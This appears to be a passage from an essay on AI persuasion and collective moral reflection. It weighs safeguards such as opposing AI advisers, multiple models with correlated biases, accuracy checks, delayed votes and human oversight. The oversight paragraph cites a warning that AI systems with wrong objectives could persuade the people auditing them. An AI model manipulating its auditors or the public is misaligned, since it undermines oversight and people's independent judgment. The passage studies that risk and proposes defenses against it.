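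Handing decisions to AI, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, would avoid some of these problems, because it would matter less whether humans were easily persuaded. But humans would still have to decide when to hand decisions over and to which system, and AI advisers could influence that choice too.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

None of the experiments tested a safeguard for collective moral reflection. Some of their results do bear on how well particular safeguards might work.

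A person could hear from two AI systems that argue for opposite sides. The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments suggest that a second AI can reverse the first one's effect. But both sides have to be argued equally well. In the voice study on feminism, GPT-4o was much more persuasive on one side than on the other. If its two effects added up, someone who heard both sides would still end up about 6 points out of 100 closer to the view that the model argued better. Hearing both sides also wouldn't correct an assumption that the two systems share.

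**Several independent models.** If people used many models with unrelated leanings, the leanings would partly cancel. Suppose each model's push has a typical size of $s$ and the pushes of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. Spread evenly over $m$ models, the population would receive an average push with a typical size of

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

If six models each typically push attitudes by 2 points, their average push is typically 0.8 points when their leanings are unrelated, but 1.8 points when the correlation between their leanings is 0.8. In the second case, adding any number of models would still leave it at about 1.8. The real correlation may well be high, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the effects of their six models and cite research in which political biases were highly correlated across models. Their own result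 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Still, buying the same kind of advice from six companies is probably not much of a safeguard.

**Accuracy checks** are most useful where facts decide the question, as with conspiracy theories. They would do less to limit persuasion on policies, and no fact-checker can settle whether it is worse to break a promise or to let a stranger suffer. They would therefore protect what Torges calls learning much better than what he calls becoming.

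When the AI was limited to human speed and message length, it still influenced people, but no more than coached debaters did. Such a limit would put human advocates back on equal terms with AI, which might be worthwhile in a public debate, but it would also slow down every useful explanation.

**Delayed votes.** A society could vote on an important question, wait, and vote again. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation had faded after five to ten months, so a delay of that length would remove most of a sudden shift in opinion. The delay would do little if people kept talking with the same AI. In the example with weekly conversations and 83% of the effect surviving each month, the shift settles at about 12 points however long the vote is delayed. If people stopped consulting the AI for six months, it would fall to about 4 points. Useful information would also fade during the delay,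 unless people could look up the arguments again before the second vote.

**Human oversight.** Someone has to check whether AI advisers favor one side, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Auditors could reduce this risk by relying less on conversations with the system and more on randomized comparisons like those used in this research. If two groups of citizens used different advisers, researchers would need only about 6,000 people in total to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference in one survey. Finding a comparison group that uses no AI would be harder, and keeping its members from talking with AI users would be harder still.
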